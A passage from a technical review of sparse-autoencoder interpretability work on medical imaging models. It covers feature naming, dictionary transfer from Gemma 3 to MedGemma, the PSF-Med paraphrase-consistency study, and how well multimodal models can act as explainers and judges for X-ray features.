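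Comparing 21 names with two overstates the SAE's improvement, because it had many more features than there were neurons. If the team scored every live feature, 0.37% of the features got names (21 of about 5,700), compared with 0.39% of the neurons (two of 512). A judge guessing at random would reach 70% accuracy on 60 images about once in 750 attempts, which would produce about eight of the 21 names. Some of the signal is probably real, since the distribution of accuracies favoured the SAE over both the raw neurons and a control with shuffled names. But four of the 21 names are variants of a right-sided effusion, so the names cover fewer than 21 separate clinical concepts.

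### A medical and a general encoder on the same scans

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) asked whether medical training makes an encoder's features easier to name. They trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors that BiomedParse, a biomedical model, and DINOv3, a general-purpose one, produced for the same 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. Their control was a copy of BiomedParse with random weights.

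The team used Matryoshka SAEs, which order features in groups, starting with the smallest. The two SAEs they selected each have 8,192 features, with an average of 160 active per slice for BiomedParse and 40 for DINOv3. The nesting separated common features from rarer ones. In the BiomedParse dictionary, the median feature was active on about 40,000 slices in the smallest group and 1,200 in the last.

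To score how well a feature keeps to a single meaning, the team took the ten slices on which it was most active and looked up which of 121 organs each slice contained:

M = C × S

C is the average overlap between the organ sets of pairs of slices (the number of organs both slices contain divided by the number found in either). S is 1 minus the normalised entropy of the organ counts, so it is high when a few organs dominate. Each configuration's score is the average M of its ten best features. The ranges in the table cover 32 configurations per encoder.

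| Encoder | Variance explained (R²) | Single-meaning score | AUC kept with 10 features | Descriptions ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | 0.036–0.394 | 87.8% | 70 of 100 |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.356–0.714 | 82.4% | 83 of 100 |
| Random weights | 0.587–0.915 | 0.038–0.202 | not reported | not tested |

The general encoder has clearer features than the medical one, although its reconstructions are worse. Wesp and colleagues conclude that the richness of an encoder's representations matters more than medical training, but the evidence is only suggestive because they compared one encoder of each kind.

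An SAE can reconstruct the random encoder's vectors with an R² of up to 0.915, yet classifiers that use the SAE's features to identify anatomy reach an AUC of only 0.606 to 0.651. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains anything clinical, and MedSAE's 98% is not enough by itself. Abdulaal and colleagues saw a hint of the same problem when they doubled SAE-Rad's dictionary. The explained variance rose from 84.3% to 90.9%, but the RadFact F1 in their small test fell from 33.8 to 32.2.

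The percentages for ten features also overstate how much performance is kept, because they are measured from an AUC of zero rather than from chance. BiomedParse reaches an AUC of 0.907 with the full vectors, and 87.8% of that is about 0.80. But random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, which would count as 55% on this scale, and the random encoder would get around 70%. If we measure from chance instead, ten features keep about 73% of BiomedParse's performance and 61% of DINOv3's, which is still a lot for so few features.

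To describe the 100 features with the highest M, a 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma received five varied images for each feature and metadata such as the scan type, anatomy and patient's age. A second copy then ranked the correct description against four others. Random choice would rank it first 20% of the time. The other four descriptions came from randomly chosen features, so telling an abdominal CT from a brain MRI would often be enough to identify the correct one.

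Some features may also be narrower than their scores suggest. The median feature in the last group of the DINOv3 dictionary was active on only 152 slices, fewer than the roughly 490 in an average scan. Such a feature could respond mainly to one patient and still have a high M, because neighbouring slices show the same organs.

The team also searched for images by text, matching the words of a query to feature descriptions. In the one query they tried, for abdominal CT slices of an elderly patient, DINOv3's features retrieved the right kind of slice but didn't capture the patient's age, while BiomedParse's retrieved chest slices. The collection covers only normal anatomy, so these features describe organs, scan types and viewing planes. The results don't show that either encoder has a nameable feature for a tumour or a haemorrhage.

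### Names from pathologists' outlines

Disease features are easier to check in pathology because pathologists can outline them on a slide. In 2024, Le and colleagues decomposed the vectors of a pathology encoder and found features related to cell types, tissue structure and technical variation. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026), Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis instead started from a list of structures that pathologists use to grade prostate cancer and looked for matching features.

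The researchers first trained an ordinary Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 features on prostate biopsies, using vectors from the pathology encoder UNI2-h that each cover about 32 micrometres of tissue. They then continued training on 812 tissue samples on which three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform glands (glands with a sieve-like pattern of holes). For each structure, a small added layer learned to predict what share of the pathologists had marked a given spot. A penalty limited how many features the layer could use, and the features it kept were named after the structure. This named 69 features. By comparison, *SCALE* (2026) treats each of 12,288 features from the same encoder as a candidate concept, which is a much looser standard.

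The names are partly imposed, since the SAE itself continued to change during this step. But they hold up on new data. Adding up the cribriform features gives a map of where such glands are, and on biopsies from another hospital the map detected them with an AUC of 0.849. A network that the team trained directly on the pathologists' outlines reached 0.822. (The samples were small, and the 95% interval for the first figure runs from 0.723 to 0.984.)

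The method also makes it matter less that retraining an SAE can produce a different dictionary. Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated the naming step seven times, three of them with newly trained SAEs, and the accuracy of five of their six maps changed by less than 0.01. The exception was comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside tumour glands), which had only five features and few outlines to learn from. The method still leaves 1,979 features unnamed.

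Other nameable features have nothing to do with disease. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) compared images of the same prostate tissue from two acquisition setups, using a linear classifier to find the SAE features that distinguished them. They then set those features to zero and predicted whether the cancer would return within five years. On data from the two setups, removing 256 setup-related features raised the AUC from 0.693 to 0.696. On four unfamiliar setups, it rose from 0.609 to 0.622, but only after they removed 3,500 of the 3,840 features. These gains are small, but the encoder clearly represents how a slide was prepared and scanned, and a classifier could mistakenly rely on that.

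### What a feature in the encoder leaves open

These results show what an encoder represents, but only an intervention can show whether anything depends on it.

In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on a fine-tuned version of Mammo-CLIP, a contrastive model for mammograms and their reports. The fine-tuning was for detecting suspicious calcifications. Replacing the encoder's vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions reduced the AUC by less than 2%. The drop was also below 2% for the version without fine-tuning and for the detection of masses, so one dictionary worked for several closely related models. *Mammo-FM* (2025) reports nearly unchanged performance for a dictionary of the same size on another mammography encoder.

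Nakka then kept only the features with the highest average strength in each class and set the rest to zero. In several cases, keeping ten nearly restored the AUC, and removing more than ten of them made it drop sharply. But ranking features by average strength also selects those that are active everywhere. One of the leading features responded to the background and was active whether or not there were calcifications. Without a control that removes other features of similar strength, we can't tell whether the AUC dropped because the classifier lost clinical information or because it lost a large part of its input.

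The leading features did not locate the lesions well either. Even with a lenient overlap criterion, the best average precision was 0.278 for calcifications and 0.316 for masses.

Zafeiriou and colleagues used a grading network whose only input is the SAE's features. It assigns tissue to Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, in which the glands are progressively less organised. Removing the named features for a pattern reduced the number of places assigned to it by 97.6% for pattern 3, 48.7% for pattern 4 and 89.9% for pattern 5. As a control, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features for each pattern, and the largest reduction was 14.9%.

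The random sets matched the named features in number and in how often they are active, but not in how strongly they activate. The named features account for 42% of the total activation in tumour tissue, so matching on strength as well would probably narrow the gap but would be unlikely to close it. Removing the pattern 3 features also increased pattern 4 assignments by 52%, which suggests that missing evidence of well-formed glands makes the network more likely to predict worse cancer.

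This test works because the SAE sits between the encoder and the grading network, so the network can access the image only through the SAE. In a report-writing model like MAIRA-2, the decoder also receives text, and its output may not depend on a given feature in the patch vectors. A dictionary for the class token gives even less direct evidence about what this kind of decoder uses, because the decoder works from the patches.

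None of these studies ran the equivalent experiment, which would be to remove a pacemaker feature from the patch vectors before they reach the adapter and see whether the pacemaker disappears from the report. Until someone does, encoder features are most useful for tracing omissions. If a reliable pneumothorax feature is active but the report doesn't mention a pneumothorax, the encoder detected it and a later part of the model lost the information. If the feature is inactive, we learn less, because the SAE may have missed something the encoder represented.

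## Can a dictionary trained on a general model be reused on its medical version?

Researchers trained most of the dictionaries described so far on the medical model they wanted to explain. Reusing a dictionary from that model's general-purpose parent would take much less data and computing. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters to produce Gemma Scope 2, its collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. Anyone can download these dictionaries and use a public website to look up what their features respond to. Reusing them could also save much of the labelling work that made Bouzid and colleagues settle for a smaller dictionary.

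MedGemma is the obvious model for testing this because it keeps Gemma 3's architecture. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) applied a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary to MedGemma 4B and found a feature that partly explains why the model changes its answer when a question is reworded. The result is useful, but the feature relates to the question's text, and we still don't know how well the dictionary represents what MedGemma learned about X-rays.

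### What medical training can break

A reused dictionary has fixed directions, but medical training changes the model's activations. Suppose the general model produces the activation h for some input and the medical model produces h + δ. If δ is a combination of a few directions in the dictionary, some features become stronger or weaker and the dictionary still works. Otherwise, the SAE can't express δ, which becomes part of the reconstruction error. This could happen when the model learns a concept that the dictionary lacks, such as the position of a tube's tip relative to the carina.

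Medical training can also give an old direction a new meaning, which is harder to notice because the reconstruction can remain accurate. For example, a feature for queues and lines of text might start responding to central venous lines, which would make its old label wrong.

The dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* may work poorly on image tokens even in Gemma 3 itself, without any medical training, because McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained them on text alone. They used text like that in Gemma 3's own training data for the base models, and public chat prompts with Gemma's responses for the chat models. A dictionary for image tokens needs new training. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) trained some for the decoder of Gemma 4, using only the 280 image tokens from each of 50,000 images.

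### How to check a borrowed dictionary

The simplest check is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the reconstruction error with the error from always predicting the mean activation h̄:

FVU = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

The dictionary's reconstruction error should be measured on medical inputs, separately for image and text tokens. MedGemma represents an X-ray with 256 image tokens, so a 20-token question makes up only 7% of the tokens in a combined average. Running the same inputs through the general model would also show how much of the error comes from medical training and how much from unfamiliar inputs.

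However, a low FVU can hide poor reconstruction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a few extremely large activations can put most of the variance along one direction, which an SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. If that direction accounts for a share w of the variance, the FVU for everything else is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported figure. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B left 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction. For Gemma Scope 2, the second figure was a median of 2.1 times the first.

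Another check replaces the activation with its reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, express this as the loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and L₀ is the loss when zeros replace it. With made-up losses of 1.5, 1.9 and 9.5, the loss recovered is 95%, but the increase of 0.4 still makes the correct token about a third less probable on average. The raw increase is therefore more informative. In radiology, it should also be measured separately on the words that name findings, because stock phrases are easy to predict and could hide a larger increase on those words.

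Neither check can detect a change in what a feature means. To detect one, researchers have to repeat the detection test with the old labels, using the medical model's activations on medical examples.

Evidence from general models is moderately encouraging. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's dictionaries to pruned Gemma models, in which some weights had been set to zero. For Gemma 3 1B, the FVU was 0.011 before pruning. Removing half the weights raised it to 0.077 when they were chosen by size alone, and to 0.024 with Wanda, which also considers the activations each weight multiplies. Pruning by size alone reduced the number of active features per token from 11.4 to 4.5, so this count can serve as a warning sign that takes little compute. But medical training could worsen a dictionary's fit more than pruning does, because pruning doesn't teach a model anything new. For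 Gemma 2 2B, the FVU was 0.267 even before pruning, so no single cutoff suits every model.

Fine-tuning a base model into a chat model is a closer comparison. McDougall and colleagues adapted their base dictionaries to the chat model by continuing to train them on chat data, and cite earlier work by Kissane and colleagues as evidence that few features need replacing. But O'Neill and colleagues cite another result from Kissane's group, which found features for refusing a request in dictionaries trained on chat data but not in those trained on pretraining text. A dictionary that transfers well on average can therefore still miss a behaviour that fine-tuning added.

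### Medical models that contradict themselves

PSF-Med is both a benchmark and a study of one model's internals. The benchmark tests whether a model gives the same answer when someone rephrases a question about an X-ray. Its 26,850 questions cover images from Boston, Spain and Vietnam, and come with 92,856 paraphrases. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and Sadanandan and Behzadan kept only those that GPT-5-mini judged would have the same yes/no answer as the original question for every possible X-ray. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed on 458 of 500 pairs.

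A flip is a change from yes to no or the reverse. On MIMIC-CXR, flip rates ranged from 3.3% to 36.8%. The paper's stated total is nine models, but its results table lists ten, including MedGemma 4B and two further fine-tuned versions of it. The version with LoRA on all 34 layers had the lowest flip rate, but its accuracy on the Spanish images was only 40.0%, compared with 59.0% for the unmodified model. Swapping a term for a synonym caused flip rates of 6–8%, while changes such as "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?" caused rates of 25–35%.

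A model can also be consistent because it pays little attention to the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested this by replacing each X-ray with a blank image, and then with another patient's X-ray:

| Model | Flip rate | Same answer with a blank image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

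The larger MedGemma (27B) is the most consistent of the three and depends least on the image. Without the X-ray, it changed its answer on 15.2% of questions about whether a finding is present, compared with 44.3% for the 4B model. This doesn't mean that the 27B model ignores the image on the other 85%. If 85% of the questions asked about absent findings, a perfect model that always answers "no" to a blank image would also give the same answer 85% of the time. The difference between the two MedGemma models is more informative because both answered the same questions, and it suggests that the smaller model's answers depend more on the image.

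MedGemma 4B's flip rate on MIMIC-CXR is 6.7% in one of the paper's tables, 15.6% in another and 18.2% in a third. Part of the difference probably comes from counting individual paraphrases in one place and questions with at least one flip in another. The question sets also differ, since the image tests used 2,499 MIMIC-CXR questions about the presence of a finding and the final benchmark contains only 956. The larger set presumably dates from before GPT-5-mini filtered the paraphrases. GPT-5-mini rejected 93.3% of the paraphrases with negation patterns, which also caused the most flips, so some flips in the larger set may be reasonable answers to paraphrases that changed the question's meaning.

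### A feature for formal questions

Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 clear flips from MIMIC-CXR to find out what changes inside MedGemma 4B. They recorded the residual stream after layer 17 at the last token of each prompt and encoded it with a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of 16,384 features. They subtracted the feature strengths for the original question from those for the paraphrase. Feature 3818 consistently showed one of the largest differences.

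The researchers varied the wording of questions to test what the feature responds to. Its strength was 342 for "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" but 68 for "Any evidence of X here?", and 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" but 23 for "Big heart?". They conclude that the feature responds to formal language and makes the model more reluctant to answer "yes".

The first part of the explanation is plausible, although these pairs also differ in length and grammar. The second part doesn't fit one of the five published flips, in which the model answers "no" to "Does this show atelectasis?" and "yes" to the more formal "Is there evidence of lung collapse?". Of the 158 flips, 64 go from "no" to "yes", but we can't tell how many contradict the explanation without knowing the feature's strength in each case.

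To test whether the feature affects the answer, they removed only its change in strength Δf from the paraphrase's activation, where d is the feature's direction:

h_patched = h_paraphrase − Δf · d

The decision margin is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". On average, the patch recovered 44.8% of the margin (95% interval 40.1–49.5%), and it fully reversed 23 of the 158 flips, or 15%. A partial recovery often isn't enough to change the answer. For example, if the margin falls from +1 to −2, recovering 45% of the difference raises it only to −0.65, which is still a "no".

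The same patch on 158 questions without a flip changed the margin by only 0.03 on average. This is a weak control, because the feature may hardly have changed in those cases, and positive and negative effects could also cancel out. The tests in which they set features to zero for every question are more convincing:

| Change to MedGemma 4B or its questions | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
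| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| A control feature of similar strength set to zero | 15.4% | 78.1% |
| Five other features that predict flips set to zero | 14.1% | not reported |
| Questions rewritten to a template | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Template and feature 3818 set to zero | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Setting feature 3818 to zero cut flips by a relative 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. On the Spanish images, it cut flips by 20%, from 42.4% to 33.8%, and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The control feature had almost no effect in either test, so the reduction is unlikely to be a side effect of editing the activations, though this rests on a single control feature. The paper also reports that zeroing any one of the five features with the largest changes, including 3818, reduces flips by 18–31%, so feature 3818 may not be unusual. The edit made MedGemma more consistent but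 less accurate.

These tests used 4,407 MIMIC-CXR questions, more than the 3,266 in the final benchmark, so the doubts about unfiltered paraphrases apply here too. The edit also worked best on paraphrases that changed how the question framed the presence of a finding.

The template is a stronger alternative than the table suggests. It rewrites every question about a recognised finding as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?". When both wordings of a question become the same sentence, the model receives identical inputs and, with the deterministic decoding used here, must give identical answers. The remaining flips must therefore come from questions that the rules didn't convert, or whose two wordings they converted into different sentences. A better list of synonyms would probably remove many of these flips without access to the model's internals.

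It is also unclear why layer 17 is the right place to look. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that feature 3818 is strongest there, out of seven layers. But Google trained a separate dictionary for each layer, so feature 3818 in one has no particular relation to feature 3818 in another. If they instead used the layer 17 dictionary for all seven layers, we would expect it to work best at layer 17.

They suggest that another training run would yield a feature with the same role but a different number. This is worth testing because Delisle and Tan found that in several general models, most of the 50 features with the largest effects did not recur in a second run. The two Gemma 2 models they tested did not have this problem, but they did not test Gemma 3. Google released extra training runs for one combination of dictionary size and sparsity at layer 17, so at least a partial check would be fairly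 easy.

### Gemma 2 or Gemma 3, and which tokens?

The main text of *PSF-Med* describes both MedGemma 4B as built on Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope 2 as trained on Gemma 2. Google's documents contradict both statements. The MedGemma report describes a Gemma 3 architecture, and according to Google's model card, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the dictionaries that Sadanandan and Behzadan list in their appendix were trained on Gemma 3 4B. The "2" in "Gemma Scope 2" refers to the edition of the toolkit.

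The mistake appears to be only in the description. According to the appendix, MedGemma has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers, while the Gemma 2 models that Delisle and Tan tested have 26 or 42 layers and vectors of 2,304 or 3,584 numbers. A dictionary trained on either Gemma 2 model would not fit MedGemma, so the experiment did use one from the right family.

There is much less evidence that this dictionary works on MedGemma. Sadanandan and Behzadan report an FVU of 0.54% and call the reconstruction faithful, but they do not say which tokens they measured it on, or whether the activations came from MedGemma. The figure appears in a table of the dictionary's settings, so it could describe Gemma 3 on ordinary text. It could also be an average over MedGemma's prompts, or cover only the last token of each question. We would need a separate figure for image tokens to know whether the dictionary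 can represent an X-ray. If the median ratio for Gemma Scope 2 applies here, the FVU outside the dominant direction would be about 1.1%, which is still low.

The feature study doesn't depend much on this number. It subtracts one feature's direction from the activation and leaves the rest alone, so reconstruction error doesn't enter the model. It also intervenes at a text token, where a dictionary trained on text is most likely to work. The dictionary was useful on MedGemma, but the study reports no test of whether feature 3818 also responds to formal language in Gemma 3, so whether the feature kept its meaning is still unknown.

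A larger dictionary is probably better for finding medical concepts. Google generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features, and it offers both sizes for four of this model's layers, including layer 17.

### Training on medical text instead

O'Neill and colleagues tested how much worse a general dictionary performs on medical text when the model itself hasn't changed. They trained new dictionaries on layer 20 of two ordinary Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. Their dictionaries explained about 15–20% more variance than Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries at every sparsity they tried, and recovered more of the loss. They used only 49 million tokens, while Google trained each of its dictionaries on at least 4 billion.

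Their features were also more clinical. They list features for infectious mononucleosis and for fractures of the femur, both with a detection score of 1.00, while their examples from Gemma Scope include features for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". These are selected examples, but a general dictionary plausibly uses much of its capacity for common words.

The result may not carry over fully to radiology because about 94% of the training examples are entrance-exam questions from one collection. The test text probably came from the same source, so part of the advantage could come from learning the exam format. A dictionary trained on such questions might do much worse on X-ray reports, and it would have the same problem with image tokens as Gemma Scope 2.

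A middle course is to start from the general dictionary and continue training it on the medical model's activations. Google made its chat dictionaries this way. McDougall and colleagues report that it speeds up training and lets researchers compare the two versions feature by feature. For MedGemma, this comparison would show which features changed the most.

Adapting the dictionary to a medical model might take a manageable amount of data. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, changed the objective for only the last 25 million training tokens, so that the SAE also learned to preserve the model's predictions. This removed 20–50% of the extra loss caused by splicing the SAE's reconstruction into the model. That much data is realistic for radiology, since Bouzid and colleagues had more than 25 million vectors for MAIRA-2. However, Karvonen used each dictionary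 only on the model it was trained on, and moving one to a medical descendant may take more data. Researchers would also need to recheck the feature labels afterwards, since features can change during training.

### Comparing the two models directly

A crosscoder avoids the choice between an old dictionary and a new one by training a single dictionary on both models. It runs the same input through the general model g and the medical model m, and uses one list of feature strengths to reconstruct both activations:

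f = σ(E_g h_g + E_m h_m + b)

ĥ_g = D_g f + c_g

ĥ_m = D_m f + c_m

Each feature has a direction in each model. If the direction is close to zero in the general model but not in the medical one, medical training probably created the feature. If both directions are substantial, the two models share the feature. Comparing the directions would help researchers decide which of Gemma 3's labels are worth testing on MedGemma and which features need new labels.

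The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 can't be used to compare a general model with its medical version, because they combine several layers of one model. A new crosscoder would also need the dominant direction removed from both inputs. When Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, only 3–4% of the 50 most important features recurred in another training run. Removing the dominant direction raised this to 83–93%. Without that step, a list of features attributed to medical training could mostly reflect the crosscoder's random starting point.

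## Which model can name the features when general models misread medical images?

Every dictionary described so far has thousands of features that need names. For general-purpose models, researchers usually get the names from a stronger model. Bouzid and colleagues cite a 2024 precedent, *Large Multimodal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multimodal Models*, in which a larger multimodal model explained the visual features of a general model built much like MAIRA-2.

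The MAIRA-2 team didn't trust GPT-4o to interpret X-rays, so they gave it only text. They suggest that an explainer model skilled in radiology might uncover more interpretable features. Any improvement would depend on how much the text leaves out and whether such a model exists in 2026.

### What a label from text leaves out

Bouzid and colleagues also tried adding the findings section of the radiologist's report to each example, as a substitute for the image. This did not increase the number of interpretable features. But many of the examples already contained part of that section, so adding it provided little new information. The section also couldn't provide anything that the radiologist had left out.

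Radiologists' reports can omit many findings. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, studied 478 emergency patients in Seoul who had an X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. The radiologists' X-ray reports mentioned only 87 of the 202 pleural effusions that CT showed (43%), and about a fifth of the enlarged hearts and of the nodules or masses. Some of the findings they left out were probably invisible on the X-ray. But AIRead, a commercial model that received only the X-ray, reported 138 of the effusions and wrongly reported one in 22 of the 276 patients without any. Many of the effusions the radiologists left out must therefore have been visible. The omission rate is probably lower in MIMIC-CXR, because these Korean reports were very short, with a median length of five words.

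Suppose a feature were active for every effusion, whether or not the report mentioned it. At this hospital, fewer than half of the reports for its active examples would mention an effusion, so a text-only explainer might name the feature after something more common in the reports. The feature would then get a wrong label and probably a low score, even though it represents the finding perfectly.

Reports also rarely describe the exact shape of an opacity, the texture of the lung, the exposure of the film or the patient's posture. An explainer that receives images can name these. One of the 21 names that Renzulli and colleagues got from MedGemma describes a normal X-ray of a patient "in upright position". Staff often X-ray patients in bed if they are too ill to stand, so a text-only explainer could easily mistake a feature that represents posture for one that represents severe illness.

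### How well do models interpret X-rays in 2026?

The doubts about GPT-4o came from 2024 tests of GPT-4's vision, which are now mostly outdated. Some newer models do much better on Japan's board examination for diagnostic radiology. According to *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, released in November 2023, scored 45% and did no better with the images than without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 70%, and Gemini 3 Pro then performed at the level the exam requires. However, GPT-5.1, from the same generation as Gemini 3 Pro, still did not do significantly better with the images, and the Claude models improved only a little. The comparison with and without images is more relevant to labelling than the exam score, because a model can answer many exam questions from medical knowledge alone.

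Models also improved quickly on harder cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested models on 50 difficult diagnoses. Radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The lab has since released RadLE 2.0, with 200 cases and 16 models. Gemini 3 Pro almost matched the radiologists' raw accuracy, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The main score also depends on confidence. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists got 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 758. Open-weight and medical models scored much lower and attempted nearly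 every case, often with misplaced confidence. An explainer that answers this way would give specific clinical names to features it can't interpret.

Labelling is easier than RadLE in one respect, since the explainer mostly has to recognise ordinary findings in ordinary images, but it also has to notice more than the most obvious finding. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven frontier systems on 32 real cases and concluded that the models stop at the first finding. The test is small and comes from a company, so the evidence is tentative. If the conclusion is correct, an explainer might label a feature for atelectasis as effusion because the two often occur together and effusion is easier to see.

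Performance also varies with the type of image. In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), GPT-5 identified malignancy in one collection of mammograms with 52.8% accuracy, compared with a reported 82.3% for the specialised Mammo-CLIP.

### The open-weight alternatives

Researchers who have to keep patient images on their own computers need an explainer with open weights, such as the medical models MedGemma, MAIRA-2, Lingshu and MedVersa. *ClinFusion* (2026) reports that its 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions both beat Gemini 3 Flash on six medical question-answering benchmarks. But a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model used the images. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) points out that few medical models have taken the exams that certify radiologists.

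In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight open-weight systems needed the image to answer 2,548 yes/no questions. A version of MedGemma that received no images scored 91.8% on one group of questions, because every finding in that group was present and the model usually answered "yes".

On the 1,976 questions that require the image, the general models Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B had balanced accuracies (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 63.4% and 61.0%, where guessing scores 50%. Of the medical models, MedGemma-1.5-4B scored 57.4%, and LLaVA-Med-7B scored exactly 50% because it always answered "yes". The general models are much larger, so this isn't a fair test of medical training, but it shows that a medical model isn't necessarily the better explainer. On a balanced set of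 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced each X-ray with one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. The four systems that used the image, one of them a simple classifier, changed only about half of their correct answers overall, but 67–92% for pneumonia and consolidation. For atelectasis, three of the four changed less than 6%. A model that can usably explain consolidation features could therefore be nearly useless for atelectasis features.

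### A perfect feature with an imperfect judge

These errors also affect the detection score, because the judge has to decide whether a new image fits the label. Suppose a feature is active on exactly the X-rays that show a pneumothorax, and its label is "pneumothorax". The judge has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8, and sees 100 active and 100 inactive images. It answers "yes" correctly for 70 active images and incorrectly for 20 inactive ones. Precision is 70/90, or 0.78, and recall is 0.7, so F1 is 0.74, which is below the 0.75 mark even though the feature and its label are perfect.

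For any sensitivity s and specificity c, a perfect feature scores

F1 = 2s / (s + 2 − c)

Lim and colleagues measured s and c for five models' reports, using CT as the reference. The last column of the table shows the formula applied to their figures for effusion.

| Source of the answer | Open weights | Sensitivity for effusion | Specificity for effusion | Pneumothoraces found (of 9) | F1 for a perfect effusion feature |
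|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reports | – | 43.1% | 97.5% | 7 | 0.59 |
| AIRead | No | 68.3% | 92.0% | 7 | 0.77 |
| MedGemma | Yes | 71.8% | 75.0% | 2 | 0.73 |
| MedVersa | Yes | 48.0% | 97.1% | 4 | 0.64 |
| MAIRA-2 | Yes | 43.6% | 91.3% | 5 | 0.57 |
| Lingshu | Yes | 21.3% | 90.2% | 0 | 0.32 |

A perfect effusion feature would pass only with AIRead as the judge. Two of the study's senior authors hold shares in AIRead's maker, although a colleague without ties to the company handled the data. The figures probably underestimate how well these models could judge features, because a model that doesn't mention an effusion in a report might still answer correctly when asked about it, and the images that activate a feature most may show more obvious cases.

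The same problem affects the 70% accuracy cutoff Renzulli and colleagues used for MedSAE. With equal numbers of active and inactive images, a perfect feature's accuracy equals the judge's balanced accuracy. No system that Lotfinia and colleagues tested exceeded 68.5% on questions about whether a finding was present, so a perfect feature for an average finding would miss the cutoff. Some of the MedSAE features that MedGemma failed to name could therefore be good.

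If we know the judge's error rates, we can partly correct for them. Let a and b be the true shares of active and inactive images that show the finding, and let p_a and p_b be the shares for which the judge answers "yes". If the judge's error rates are the same for both groups, then

p_a − p_b = (s + c − 1)(a − b)

In the pneumothorax example, the left side is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and s + c − 1 is also 0.5, so a − b is 1 and the feature is perfect. The correction becomes unreliable when s + c − 1 is small, because dividing by it magnifies chance variation. In Lotfinia and colleagues' swap test, s + c − 1 was only 0.23 to 0.31 for the three multimodal models that used the image, compared with 0.5 for the judge in the example.

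### When the explainer shares the model's mistakes

Besides making good features look bad, a judge can make bad features look good if it makes the same mistakes as the model under study. Suppose a feature is active on exactly those X-rays that the judge from the example would call a pneumothorax. On a balanced set, 20 of every 90 active images show no pneumothorax, yet the feature would get an F1 of 1 and rank well above the perfect feature.

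Such overlap is most likely when the two models come from the same model family or learned from the same images and reports. If researchers used Qwen3-VL-32B to label the version of RadVLM built on Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, both models could make the same mistakes because of their Qwen training. A classifier based on Rad-DINO did better than every multimodal model in Lotfinia and colleagues' tests, but MAIRA-2 uses a version of Rad-DINO as its image encoder. If the encoder can't distinguish an effusion from a raised diaphragm, neither MAIRA-2 nor the classifier can.

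Using one model as both explainer and judge, as the MedSAE and MAIRA-2 studies did, is also a problem. A model that consistently confuses two findings can give a feature the wrong name and then confirm it. MedSAE used MedGemma 4B, which often gives the same answer about a blank image as about the real X-ray.

### Patient data and cost

The best image interpreters are closed models, so using one means sending patient images to another company's servers. The terms for medical collections may prohibit this even when the images are de-identified, as they are in MIMIC-CXR. Only credentialed researchers can access that collection, and Lotfinia and colleagues were not allowed to print its X-rays, so they illustrated their paper with images from a different public collection. Bouzid and colleagues accessed GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. Whether a particular arrangement is acceptable depends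 on the dataset's agreement and on whether the company stores the images or lets its staff view them.

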